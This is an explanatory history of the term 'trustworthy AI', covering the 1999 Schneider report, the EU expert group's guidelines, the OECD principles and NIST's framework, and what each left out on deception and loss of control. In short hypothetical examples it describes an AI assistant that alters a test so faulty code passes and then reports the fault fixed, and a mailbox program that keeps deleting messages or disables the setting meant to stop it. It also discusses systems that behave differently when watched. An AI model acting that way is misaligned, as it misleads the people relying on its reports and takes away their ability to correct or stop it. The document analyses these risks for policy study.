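# Where the vocabulary of trustworthy AI came from and what it left out

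## What "trustworthy" means and where the word was used before AI

"Trustworthy AI" is a policy term for AI systems that deserve people's trust. People who use the term usually define it by listing properties a system should have, such as safety, privacy, fairness and human oversight. The best-known definition comes from guidelines that a European Commission expert group drafted in 2018 and 2019. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that coordinates economic policy, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, later published their own lists. From 2023, machine-learning researchers turned such lists into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule for comparing models. Whoever writes such a list also decides what to leave out, and that choice matters a good deal for the concerns that AI systems may deceive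 people and that people may lose the ability to direct, correct or shut them down.

### The word in computing

Computer engineers called systems "trustworthy" long before the European group did, and they meant something fairly narrow. In June 1996 a committee under Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, began to study the networks that American transport, finance and energy had come to depend on. Two defence bodies, the military research funder DARPA and the National Security Agency, had asked for the study. The resulting National Research Council book, *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), broke trustworthiness down into dimensions such as correctness, security, reliability, safety and survivability.

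Under the committee's definition, which appears in InterPARES Trust's *Schneider 1999*, a system is trustworthy if it does what people require despite disruption to its surroundings, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attacks, and "does not do other things". That last clause is wide enough to cover almost any unwanted behaviour by a machine. However, the committee considered only failures caused by accidents, human error, attackers and flaws in design or code, and not those caused by a system working towards a goal that nobody meant to give it.

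The word reached a wider public in January 2002, when Bill Gates sent all full-time staff at Microsoft a memo on "Trustworthy computing". Gates wanted computing to become as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water and the telephone. He named availability, security and privacy as key aspects, and told staff to choose security whenever it competed with a new feature. Michael Howard, a security engineer who briefed Gates beforehand, recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) that the executive Craig Mundie had proposed four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business practices. Since business practices are a property of the company rather than its software, the word had already begun to describe the seller as well as the product.

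Some commentators were unimpressed by the memo. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it under a mocking introduction that raised the possibility of a "PR smokescreen". Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), a reply published the week after the memo, made the more lasting point that a company has to earn trust, and that progress towards trustworthiness is much harder to measure than progress on speed or features.

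By the 2010s engineers were applying the word "trustworthy" to machines that act on the physical world. NIST's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), written by an open group of experts, covers networks that join computers to physical equipment, such as autonomous vehicles, medical devices and energy systems. The group sorted the concerns of a system's owners, users and neighbours into nine "aspects". One of these, trustworthiness, covered security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience. Reliability meant stable, predictable performance in expected conditions, while resilience meant withstanding unexpected conditions and returning to predictable performance, even if at a lower level. The group put people's ability to monitor a system, and to modify it "if necessary", under the "functional" aspect. Although the group noted that the aspects overlap, anyone using this scheme would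 have classed a machine that nobody could correct primarily as a functional problem, and only secondarily, if at all, as a problem of trustworthiness.

American officials had already applied the word to AI, alongside concerns about control, two years before the European draft. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, issued in October 2016 by NITRD, the US programme that coordinates federal computing research, calls for AI systems that are "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy". The same chapter lists goal misspecification, a mismatch between the goals programmed into a system and those the programmer intended. It calls for research on long-term safety, including ways to confine a self-modifying system while people evaluate it. It also notes that the complex systems people widely trust tend to be ones whose users can take back control.

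The 2016 plan contains a variation of "trustworthy AI", contrary to the standard history of the term, but never defines the word. *Artificial intelligence by any other name* (Stix, 2022) compared US policy documents from before and after that draft and reported that none of the earlier ones, including the 2016 plan, mentioned any variation of the term. Stix's larger claim, that the EU was the first government body to attach clear requirements to its preferred term, does not depend on this point.

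### The rival terms

People used several other names for desirable AI in the 2010s, and Stix records who favoured each. "Ethical AI", one of the earliest, meant systems in line with human moral values. It spread widely in public and government debate, alongside worries about biased algorithms, surveillance and lost jobs, but some people took it to mean AI that is itself a moral agent. "AI for good" appealed to both industry and governments. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, adopted it for projects that apply AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. "Responsible AI" more often described the conduct of the people who build and deploy systems, and Stix suspects that companies found it more precise than talk of ethics.

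The term "beneficial AI" came from researchers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, promoted it through a conference at Asilomar in California. The conference produced a set of principles that 5,720 people signed, 1,797 of them researchers in AI and robotics. According to Stix, the term at first referred to the long-term future and to topics in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. Others later used it more loosely to mean AI that helps society and the environment.

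This is the only one of the four rival terms that Stix ties to safety research. When governments settled on "trustworthy", they chose a word previously used in network security over the one safety researchers had adopted. That doesn't mean anyone intended to exclude those researchers. The 2016 plan is evidence that "trustworthy" could cover their concerns too, if the people writing the list chose to include them.

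### Being trusted and deserving trust

Trust is an attitude a person takes towards someone or something. Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving that attitude, and either can exist without the other. Stix gives the example of the "Tinder Swindler", a con man from a 2022 documentary whose victims trusted him without good reason. Security specialists recognised the difference early on. In *Can Trust be Secured Online?*, Nissenbaum described their aim as building "trusted" systems and immediately corrected the word to "trustworthy".

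Reinhardt (2023), in *Trust in AI Ethics*, examined about 120 sets of AI guidelines and found that they conflate trust and trustworthiness. Most present trust as a good thing to build up, on the grounds that people will not adopt AI without it, and only a few warn against trusting too much. Reinhardt points out that the public might still refuse to use a system that fully deserves trust. Most of the guidelines also recommend transparency as a way to create trust, but she notes that people need trust only where they are uncertain, so the more they can see of how a system works, the less trust they need. She suggests that societies may do better to institutionalise distrust, for instance through mandatory audits.

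Stix counts at least five things that "trustworthy AI" can mean:

- people trust the system to work properly and safely;
- it deserves the trust of those who use it or come across it;
- those people see it as trustworthy;
- they experience it as trustworthy;
- it deserves everybody's trust.

Seeing and experiencing a system as trustworthy are states of mind, which a company can produce with a friendly voice or a reassuring label without changing the system itself. Worthiness raises a different difficulty because a system may deserve one person's trust and not another's. Software that ranks job applicants might serve the employer well while treating some applicants unfairly.

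### Whether a machine can be trustworthy at all

Some philosophers reject the phrase "trustworthy AI" outright. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European expert group, called it "conceptual nonsense" as soon as the guidelines came out in 2019. In a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he argued that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that an unethical company or government with good, robust AI will behave unethically more effectively.

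The reasoning behind this objection starts from a distinction between trust and reliance. People rely on seat belts and heating systems, meaning that they act on the supposition that these will work. Most philosophers think that trust takes something more. For Annette Baier the extra ingredient is an assumption of goodwill: we trust people when we count on them to act out of goodwill towards us, or at least without wishing us harm. Karen Jones, whom Bareis quotes in *The trustification of AI*, wrote that her old car is reliable rather than trustworthy, since one can only trust things that have wills. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the argument that critics such as Ryan (2020) build on this foundation:

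1. An entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations, has goodwill, or keeps to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems lack motivations, goodwill and moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

These critics hold that it makes no sense to ask whether a machine is trustworthy, much as it makes no sense to ask what colour a number is. They are therefore not accusing AI systems of being untrustworthy.

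One way out is to drop the first premise and define trustworthiness by performance. Zanotti and colleagues describe a version of this view that Ferrario and co-authors proposed with medical AI in mind. A physician starts by relying on a diagnostic system while monitoring its results and revising her beliefs about it. She trusts it once she stops gathering information and just relies on it. Zanotti and colleagues object that such accounts have difficulty distinguishing trust from reliance. An engineer in the tradition of the 1999 committee would hardly see that as a loss. Stix, too, thinks the practical goal should be systems that are legal and robust and that work as expected. She compares them to aeroplanes, which people board because the planes have passed the necessary tests.

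A harder problem with verified reliability is that good test results justify relying on a system only if it behaves the same way outside the test. For a heating system, that depends on conditions such as cold weather and worn parts. For a system that might behave differently when someone is checking, it also depends on how the system responds to being watched, and the physician who has stopped monitoring has given up her best means of finding out whether it still behaves as it did in the test.

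A different reply accepts Metzinger's view that trust belongs with people and reads "trustworthy AI" as shorthand for them. On Stix's account, we want to trust the researchers who develop a system, the firms that put it on the market and the people who test it, and we check up on them through audits, contracts and regulation. Bareis likewise places AI in a network of actors that runs from programmers to the companies that control access to platforms. He complains that the EU's regulatory framework doesn't define trust, which makes its reasoning nearly circular, with AI counted as trustworthy because the EU regulates it. But even under the shorthand reading, honest, competent developers can produce a system that behaves in ways they did not foresee. Their good character is a reason to expect them to admit and repair a fault, but it doesn't guarantee that the system has none.

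Zanotti and colleagues prefer to treat trust between people and trust in AI as separate notions with a common core, and to use the second for the ethical choices involved in designing and using a system. Any of these approaches answers the charge of nonsense, if writers say which meaning they intend. Other complaints are stronger. Stix worries that the word makes software sound like a person with hidden intentions whom one must take on faith. She adds, as a more speculative risk, that it could shift responsibility from the makers to the machine. She also observed in 2022 that no law governed what a company may call "trustworthy AI", which leaves companies free to use the label as marketing.

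The argument's second premise is that AI systems have no motivations. Zanotti and colleagues assume this because the debate concerns current systems, and artificial agents with intentions, consciousness and free will were still conjecture when they wrote in 2023. Yet a system needs neither consciousness nor free will to pursue a goal that its makers did not intend, a problem the American planners had called goal misspecification in 2016. Someone who thinks of AI purely as a tool has little reason to put that problem on a list of properties to check. Metzinger made a related complaint that the European guidelines ignored long-term risks.

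### Two senses of deception and two of oversight

The meanings of "deception" and "oversight" also depend on whether one pictures a tool or a system with goals. Deception can mean hiding that a machine is a machine. For example, a computer program might phone a restaurant and book a table without anyone there learning that the caller was a program. Policy writers have called such systems "covert AI". The restaurant is misled about what the caller is, the business that deployed the program is responsible, and a rule requiring such programs to identify themselves would fix the problem.

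In strategic deception, by contrast, a model misleads its users, developers or overseers in a way that serves a goal. Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to fix a faulty payment page. The assistant fails, changes the automated test so that the page passes, and reports that the fault is gone. The programmer already knew the assistant was an AI, so a rule requiring it to disclose that would not have helped her.

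Human oversight usually means a duty placed on people. A bank that screens loan applications with software might appoint an employee to review the refusals and give him the power to reverse them. If he approves every refusal unread, he or the bank is at fault, and better training or more time might fix the problem. But a system can also prevent oversight from working. A user might tell a program that is tidying her mailbox to stop, but it keeps deleting messages or has already switched off the setting that would have let her stop it. She has done her duty of oversight. Whether the program stops when told to depends on the program, and somebody has to test it to find out.

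## The European Union's ethics guidelines of 2018 and 2019

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published an AI strategy in April 2018. It wanted more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. In June it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked its 52 members to write ethics guidelines, then recommendations on policy and investment. The group published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019. Between those dates, it cut most of the draft's section on long-term risks, including a warning that future AI systems might lose alignment with human values. Before publishing the draft, it had already dropped the term "red lines" for uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever their benefits.

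Outsiders know about the drafting mainly through people who took part. Smuha (2019), who had coordinated the group for the Commission, describes the drafting in detail in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* and largely defends the group's work. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch published in English, relies on disappointed members, above all the philosopher Thomas Metzinger.

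### The expert group

By 2018 governments, companies and non-profits had published so many sets of AI principles that, according to Smuha, an organisation working in Europe could not easily tell which to follow. The Commission therefore asked for guidance that people could put into practice. For a principle such as protecting human autonomy, the group had to work out what developers should do. Smuha thinks this required a mixed membership of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers, companies that would apply the guidelines, and organisations representing workers and consumers.

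Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Lobbying associations brought the industry total to 26, half the group. Klöver and Fanta counted only four ethicists, and ten members from groups that defend consumers or civil rights. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that industry dominated. The software company SAP, for example, had an employee in the group and was also represented through the lobbying association DigitalEurope, and the chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection. Its members included Jaan Tallinn, who had a record of concern about advanced AI and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had promoted the Asilomar principles.

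Industry held half the seats, which was not a majority, and the rules called for adoption by consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. Smuha argues that no set of members could therefore impose its views on the rest. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody, including Metzinger, did so. However, when a group seeks consensus, a few members who object strongly to a passage can get it removed, and this group had little time to persuade objectors. The members first met on 28 June 2018 and had to give the Commission a draft by the end of the year and a final version in March 2019. They held nine meetings in all. The draft was open to public consultation for six weeks, and more than 500 commenters replied.

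### Principles borrowed from medical ethics

AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) has three layers. The top layer is a set of principles, which the group linked to the rights in the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The middle layer is ten requirements for AI systems, and the bottom layer is a list of questions a developer can use to check a particular product. In this draft, trustworthy AI has two components: an "ethical purpose", which includes obeying the law, and technical robustness.

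The group took its five principles from AI4People, a project with thirteen authors, four of whom also sat on the group: the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi. AI4People started with nine principles proposed by the European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, and 36 others from sources such as the Asilomar conference. It sorted these under four headings that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had devised for medicine: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. It added a fifth, explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and hold someone accountable for it.

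Medical ethics is mostly about how a professional should treat a patient. When the group applied its headings to AI, it likewise wrote mostly about what developers and deployers owe to the people their systems affect. Under "do no harm" it discussed discrimination, manipulation, privacy, political polarisation and the environment. Under autonomy, which it defined as "freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems", it listed a consumer's rights to know when one is dealing with an AI system, to opt out and to withdraw. It did not discuss keeping control of powerful machines there, though the definition could easily have led to that subject. The Asilomar principles include one about strict control of self-improving AI, but nothing of it remained in the five principles after the group sorted it under these headings. The group raised the subject only later in the draft, among the controversial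 concerns.

The final version has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence is missing. Smuha lists it among the most controversial points the group discussed but doesn't say what the objection was. Some of its content, such as sustainability and support for democracy, reappears in a new requirement on societal and environmental wellbeing.

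### How red lines became critical concerns

According to Klöver and Fanta, Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining red lines. They organised several workshops and drew up a number of red lines, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as practised in China, automated facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger says that the group's many industry representatives then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed from the whole document. Pachl gave a similar account and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

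Both witnesses were on the losing side, but the AI HLEG draft of December 2018 is consistent with their account, since neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in it. The group must therefore have settled the matter before the public consultation, and the 500 commenters never saw a text with red lines in it. The draft they saw had a section called "Critical concerns raised by AI", whose first four items match the four examples from the workshops. The group introduced these items by saying that its members had not agreed how far these areas raised concerns, and asked the public for its views.

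The wording of each item was already full of qualifications:

- On **identification without consent**, the group wanted new ways for people to give real consent to automatic identification. Where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly warranted it, the default should be that people had not consented. It accepted identification for purposes such as detecting fraud or the financing of terrorism.
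- On **covert AI**, it was firmest. People must always know whether they are interacting with a human or a machine, and developers and deployers must make sure of it.
- On **citizen scoring**, it objected to public authorities rating people's general moral character on a large scale. For narrower scoring, as in schools or for driving licences, it asked for transparency and ideally a way to opt out.
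- On **lethal autonomous weapons**, it supported the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position, but remarked that such weapons can also reduce collateral damage.

The final version, published in April, moved these four concerns to a closing section, after the assessment list and next to examples of the good that AI can do. The December draft had included them in the first chapter, directly after the principles, as uses of AI that may conflict with those principles. A company that works through the final guidelines in order therefore finishes checking its product before it reaches these concerns.

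Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the final document no longer contains any non-negotiable ethical principles, which slightly overstates the case. Commenters had asked what to do when principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs, which Smuha quotes. The group wrote there that some rights are "absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", and gave human dignity as an example. It added that if a developer can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system should not go ahead in that form. But a red line forbids a named use, whereas this section leaves each company to decide whether its own product should go ahead, and a company that has already paid to develop the product has a reason to decide that it should.

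### From ten requirements to seven

The group also shortened its list of requirements, mostly by merging neighbours.

| Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
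| Transparency | Transparency |
| Non-discrimination; design for all | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| (no separate requirement) | Societal and environmental wellbeing |
| Accountability | Accountability |

Most of these mergers make little difference to a reader, but the first joins two rather different subjects. "Respect for human autonomy" covered, for instance, products that nudge users towards certain choices and assistants that ought to promote the user's own preferences. Under "Governance of AI autonomy", the AI HLEG draft distinguished five levels of machine autonomy and called for more testing and stricter governance as autonomy increases. It also required that systems "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser", meaning that a system should not start behaving differently once people correct it less often. That is close to a central worry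 in AI safety, and the group put it in a requirement for ordinary products, separate from the speculative material. After the merger, the final list no longer has a heading for the machine's own autonomy.

The group's treatment of robustness was less helpful on this point. It considered a system that purposefully departs from the course its makers intended, but only as a result of hacking. The American committee of 1999 had left the same gap in its account of trustworthy networks.

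The consultation also changed the definition of trustworthy AI. Many commenters thought that the draft confused ethics with law, and that companies might treat the guidelines as a substitute for legal duties. The group asked a small legal task force to remove that impression. It split the draft's "ethical purpose" in two, so that trustworthy AI now had to be lawful, ethical and robust. In response to the complaint that only people can deserve trust, the group added a paragraph extending the term to everyone who develops, deploys and uses a system.

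### The section on long-term risks

Section 5.5 of the December draft, "Potential longer-term concerns", is short, and most of the detail is in its four footnotes. A notice at the top describes the section as "highly controversial" among the members. The group began by observing that all AI at the time was confined to particular domains and needed trained people to specify its targets precisely. It added that speculative concerns could be identified over a longer horizon. Their probability might be very low from the perspective of 2018, but the harm could be very high, so the group thought it worth keeping them in view and investing in research to reduce the uncertainty.

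It gave three examples. The first was artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems with subjective experience. Such systems might suffer in large numbers or have a claim to rights, and laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already trying to build them. The second was artificial moral agents, which would make their own moral judgements and act on them, making it harder to keep humans responsible. The third was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that is not limited to one domain and improves itself without supervision.

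In the third case, according to footnote 20, an AGI that can develop a more powerful successor might lose alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because "goal-permanence and value alignment would not be assured" during such a complex process. Suppose engineers check that a system faithfully pursues the goal they gave it, and the system then designs a successor, which designs another, and so on. The engineers have checked only the first system. If the goal shifts slightly at any step, later systems may inherit the shift, add to it, and become harder to correct.

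The group added that none of this applied to current systems. This view of the problem was too narrow, because goal misspecification, which the American research plan of 2016 had already listed, can happen with a simple system that never improves itself. Tying the loss of alignment to self-improving AGI, and placing it next to machine consciousness, made it easy for sceptics to reject the whole section.

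Smuha calls the question of AGI and artificial moral agents the "most blatant example" of conflicting comments in the consultation. The expert group's members were just as divided, and argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting before adopting the text. In their AlgorithmWatch report, Klöver and Fanta write that Dignum and Floridi threatened to withdraw from the group if these concerns stayed in the text. Smuha names nobody, but she notes that on the most controversial points, including AGI, opinions often did not divide between industry and everyone else. That is consistent with the AlgorithmWatch report, since Dignum and Floridi were both academics.

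The final version reduces the section to a footnote and a short paragraph on page 35, the last of the critical concerns. Klöver and Fanta overlook the paragraph and write that only a hint in a footnote survived. The paragraph describes long-term concerns as hypothetical and recommends assessing them regularly. Consciousness, moral agents and AGI now appear only in the footnote, which mentions that some consider them examples of long-term concerns while many others find them unrealistic. The final version no longer explains how a system could lose alignment with human values, so readers don't learn what the worried experts thought might go wrong.

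Those who wanted the section removed had a reasonable case, most of which can be reconstructed from Smuha's account. Nearly everyone in the group agreed that it was important to assess long-term risks, but they disagreed about whether these particular things counted as risks, when researchers disputed whether anyone could build AGI at all. The guidelines were also for practitioners, and the Commission had asked for steps they could take. A firm that makes software for reading medical scans can do nothing about machine consciousness. If the guidelines had discussed it, such a firm might have seen them as science fiction and found their advice on bias and privacy easier to ignore.

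This is a good argument against most of section 5.5. It is weaker against the worry about control, because a developer doesn't have to believe in AGI to check whether an existing system stops when told to, or whether it still pursues the intended goal in conditions that the tests did not cover. The argument also assumed that AI would stay narrow for a long time, but within four years of the final guidelines companies were selling language models that could write essays, legal letters and computer code. Smuha's conclusion that AI is "nothing more than an application, system or tool, developed by human beings" shows how strongly the picture of AI as a tool shaped the discussion.

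Metzinger had outside help in arguing the other side. In the blog post *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, recalls working with him on passages for the guidelines late in the process. None of them made it into the final version, and Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment with the result.

### What the guidelines cover on oversight and deception

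With the long-term section reduced to a paragraph, any protection against deceptive or uncontrollable systems had to come from the seven requirements. One of these, "human agency and oversight", covers fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight. Under the part on rights, developers should assess, before they build a system, whether it could interfere with freedoms such as freedom of expression. Human agency means that users can make informed decisions about AI systems and that the systems do not manipulate them.

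The final guidelines describe three arrangements for human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, people can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitor it in operation. With a human in command, people oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide whether and when to use it. A hospital that uses software to sort X-rays by urgency, for example, might have a radiologist confirm each result, have one review only a sample every week, or switch the software off for children.

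All three arrangements distribute powers among people, and they work only if the system responds when someone uses those powers. The questions in the AI HLEG draft deal more directly with the system itself. Developers were to ask whether a self-learning system has a "stop button", whether people can take control at each stage, and in what ways the system does not rely on human oversight. The group also recommended a mechanism for safely shutting a system down and restarting it, for instance after an attack. These precautions are sensible, but a developer can truthfully answer that the button exists without having checked whether it still stops the system after months of further learning. The closest the draft comes to such a check is its general advice to test the whole system's behaviour throughout its life, especially after deployment.

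In most of the passages on deception, the deceivers are people. In the section on covert AI, the group feared that "people with the power to control AI" could manipulate others on an unprecedented scale. Elsewhere, the draft notes that small changes to an image can make a system mistake a school bus for an ostrich, and that someone might exploit this to deceive the system. The final guidelines go a little further. Under the principle of respect for human autonomy, AI systems should not deceive or manipulate people, and under the transparency requirement, they should not pose as humans. Read literally, the rule against deceiving people also covers a model that lies to its developers, but the guidelines offer no way to find out whether a model does so.

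The draft's traceability provision could help detect strategic deception, though the group wrote it for another purpose. It calls for a record of the decisions a system makes and the process behind them, so that people can find out how an error happened. A complete log would show, for instance, that a programming assistant had altered a test instead of fixing the fault. But the draft has the AI systems write the log themselves, which makes it much less useful.

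The assessment list took longer than the rest. The group had planned to test it on four uses of AI (medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling by the police) but ran out of time, so it persuaded the European Commission to run a pilot with a wide range of organisations instead. The Commission collected their feedback through a survey, interviews and an online forum until 1 December 2019, and the group presented the final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) in July 2020.

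ALTAI turns the seven requirements, including human agency and oversight, into a checklist that developers and deployers fill in about their own systems. It is available as a document and as a prototype web tool. Self-assessment works best for problems that a company can see once reminded to look, such as a missing complaints procedure or a training set with few women in it. It works badly for strategic deception by an AI system, because the system may have misled the person answering the questions.

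### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger accused companies, and sometimes politicians, of "ethics washing", by which he meant cultivating a debate about ethics to postpone or prevent laws. The longer the debate lasts, the longer a company can continue its existing business. He made this accusation even though he thought the guidelines were the best document of their kind. In the op-ed excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he called them a compromise he was not proud of and described the ethics debate as decoration for a large investment strategy.

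The group stated its commercial motive openly. In the AI HLEG draft, it hoped that ethics would inspire "a unique brand of AI" and help Europe to compete. Metzinger called the basic European idea exactly right in a 2021 interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre. If people could not trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds, he said, trustworthy technology could become Europe's unique selling point. An interest in selling trustworthy products doesn't make the standard for them empty, but it gives the seller a reason to prefer a standard that is easy to meet.

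The provisions are more demanding than the charge suggests. A company that followed the guidelines would assess the effect on fundamental rights before development, let people demand an explanation when a system has a decisive influence on someone's life, open riskier systems to audit, and abandon a design if it found no acceptable trade-off. Klöver and Fanta, who are otherwise critical, found the text "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes. But they saw a gap in the demand for explanations, because researchers had not yet found an acceptable way to explain the decisions of many systems. The main weakness is that a company can ignore the guidelines without legal consequence. Metzinger and Pachl both wanted binding rules.

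Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and that an expert group has no power to make law. Many existing EU laws already applied to AI, and the group stated in the guidelines that it did not mean to replace or deter regulation. In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the group published policy recommendations. In them, it called for exploring binding rules on the critical concerns, and for considering mandatory traceability, audits and checks before deployment for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, also promised to propose legislation on AI within her first hundred days.

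The group recommended regulation, so it is unlikely to have existed only to prevent it. But according to Klöver and Fanta, it broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear of missing the deadline for the guidelines, and had not resumed by the time they wrote in April. The pause suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, but Klöver and Fanta attribute it to the Commission's timetable.

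Ethics washing is also a poor explanation for the loss of the long-term section. Companies had an obvious interest in removing red lines around products they might want to sell. But the two members who reportedly threatened to leave over AGI were academics, and their side argued that the risks were unrealistic. Someone could agree with them and still want strict laws on face recognition.

The ethicists were still disappointed after the group had finished the guidelines. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, its first outline of possible legislation. In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna who had also been a member of the group, found it unconvincing despite some good beginnings. The introduction to their article asks whether the ethicists had been no more than a fig leaf, and the English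 version, Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, accuses the Commission of failing to listen to its own experts. Some of the red lines returned a few years later as prohibitions in EU law.

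## The OECD principles and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

On 22 May 2019, six weeks after the European expert group published its final guidelines, ministers from the OECD countries adopted principles for "trustworthy AI". In June the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed a version of them. Congress later told NIST to write a framework for managing the risks of AI, and the agency published version 1.0 in January 2023. In an early paper for that framework, NIST had called for attention to catastrophic risks and to alignment, meaning that advanced AI systems pursue what people intend. Version 1.0 has one sentence on catastrophic risks and nothing on alignment in this sense. By contrast, the OECD added a clause in 2024 on overriding, repairing or retiring systems that behave in undesired ways.

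### The OECD principles of 2019

The OECD drew up its principles at the same time as the European group. Its digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to form an expert group, and more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The result, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It isn't legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. By December 2023, all 38 OECD members and eight other countries, among them Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had adhered.

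The Recommendation has five policy recommendations for governments and five principles for everyone involved with AI. In 2019 the principles were:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- human-centred values and fairness;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

Human oversight has its own heading in the European list but not in the OECD principles. In 2019 the OECD mentioned a "capacity for human determination" only as an example of a safeguard for human rights and democratic values. The transparency principle calls for people to know when they are interacting with an AI system, but it does not address strategic deception.

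The OECD defines "AI system", "stakeholders" and several other terms, but not "trustworthy", so readers have to infer its meaning from the principles. The OECD was as open about the commercial motive as the EU had been. Governments hoped that trust would speed up the adoption of AI, and that trustworthiness would become "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

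In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine that produces its outputs for a set of "human-defined objectives". NIST borrowed that phrase for the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) but removed "human-defined" before publishing version 1.0. In November 2023 the OECD changed its own wording to "explicit or implicit objectives". The change matters for loss of control because a system that has picked up a goal nobody gave it hardly fits a definition in which people set all the goals, while the new wording can include it. The EU adopted the revised definition in its AI Act.

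In May 2024 the OECD revised the principles. It replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" and asked developers and deployers to address disinformation and misuse. It also added a clause to the principle on robustness, security and safety, under which people should have ways to override, repair or safely retire systems that could do undue harm or that "exhibit undesired behaviour".

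In a report to ministers, the OECD (2024) explains the clause by referring to discussions about humans losing control over AI systems, a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that the British government convened in November 2023. In the background note to the revised Recommendation, the OECD attributes the clause only to "safety concerns".

The European group had tied loss of control to self-improving general intelligence, which many of its members thought unrealistic. That dispute doesn't affect the OECD's clause, which applies to any system, however simple and whatever the cause of its misbehaviour. Having a stop button isn't enough to satisfy the clause if the button doesn't stop the system. But the OECD left it to others to devise a test, and qualified the clause with "as appropriate". A system that hides its undesired behaviour also doesn't visibly "exhibit" it, so applying the clause then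 depends on whether someone has already recognised the risk of harm.

### How NIST got the job

The word "trustworthy" entered NIST's work through an executive order that President Trump signed in February 2019, between the draft and final versions of the European guidelines. The order directed NIST to plan the government's part in developing technical standards for reliable, robust and trustworthy AI systems. NIST finished the plan in August.

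Congress went further in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of the annual defence bill. The Act directs NIST to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI, with common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness. It names twelve: explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability. Some of these are properties of a system, some are procedures applied to it, and bias is usually considered a defect. Congress did not name human oversight or honesty, but it invited NIST to add other properties that are common across all sectors, so NIST could include either.

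NIST asked the public for information in 2021, then released a concept paper that December and drafts in March and August 2022. It invited comments each time and held three workshops.

### From three groups to one list

The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in March 2022, sorted the properties into three groups. "Technical characteristics" were accuracy, reliability, robustness, and resilience or security. Designers control these directly and can measure them by standard methods, such as counting false alarms. "Socio-technical characteristics" were explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias. NIST thought measuring these still required a good deal of human judgement. The third group, "guiding principles", contained fairness, accountability and transparency.

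In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to this scheme. They pointed out that even a technical measure needs human judgement, such as deciding how many errors are too many. They also asked why NIST had chosen these three guiding principles and no others. NIST itself had noted in an earlier paper that the European list includes human agency and oversight.

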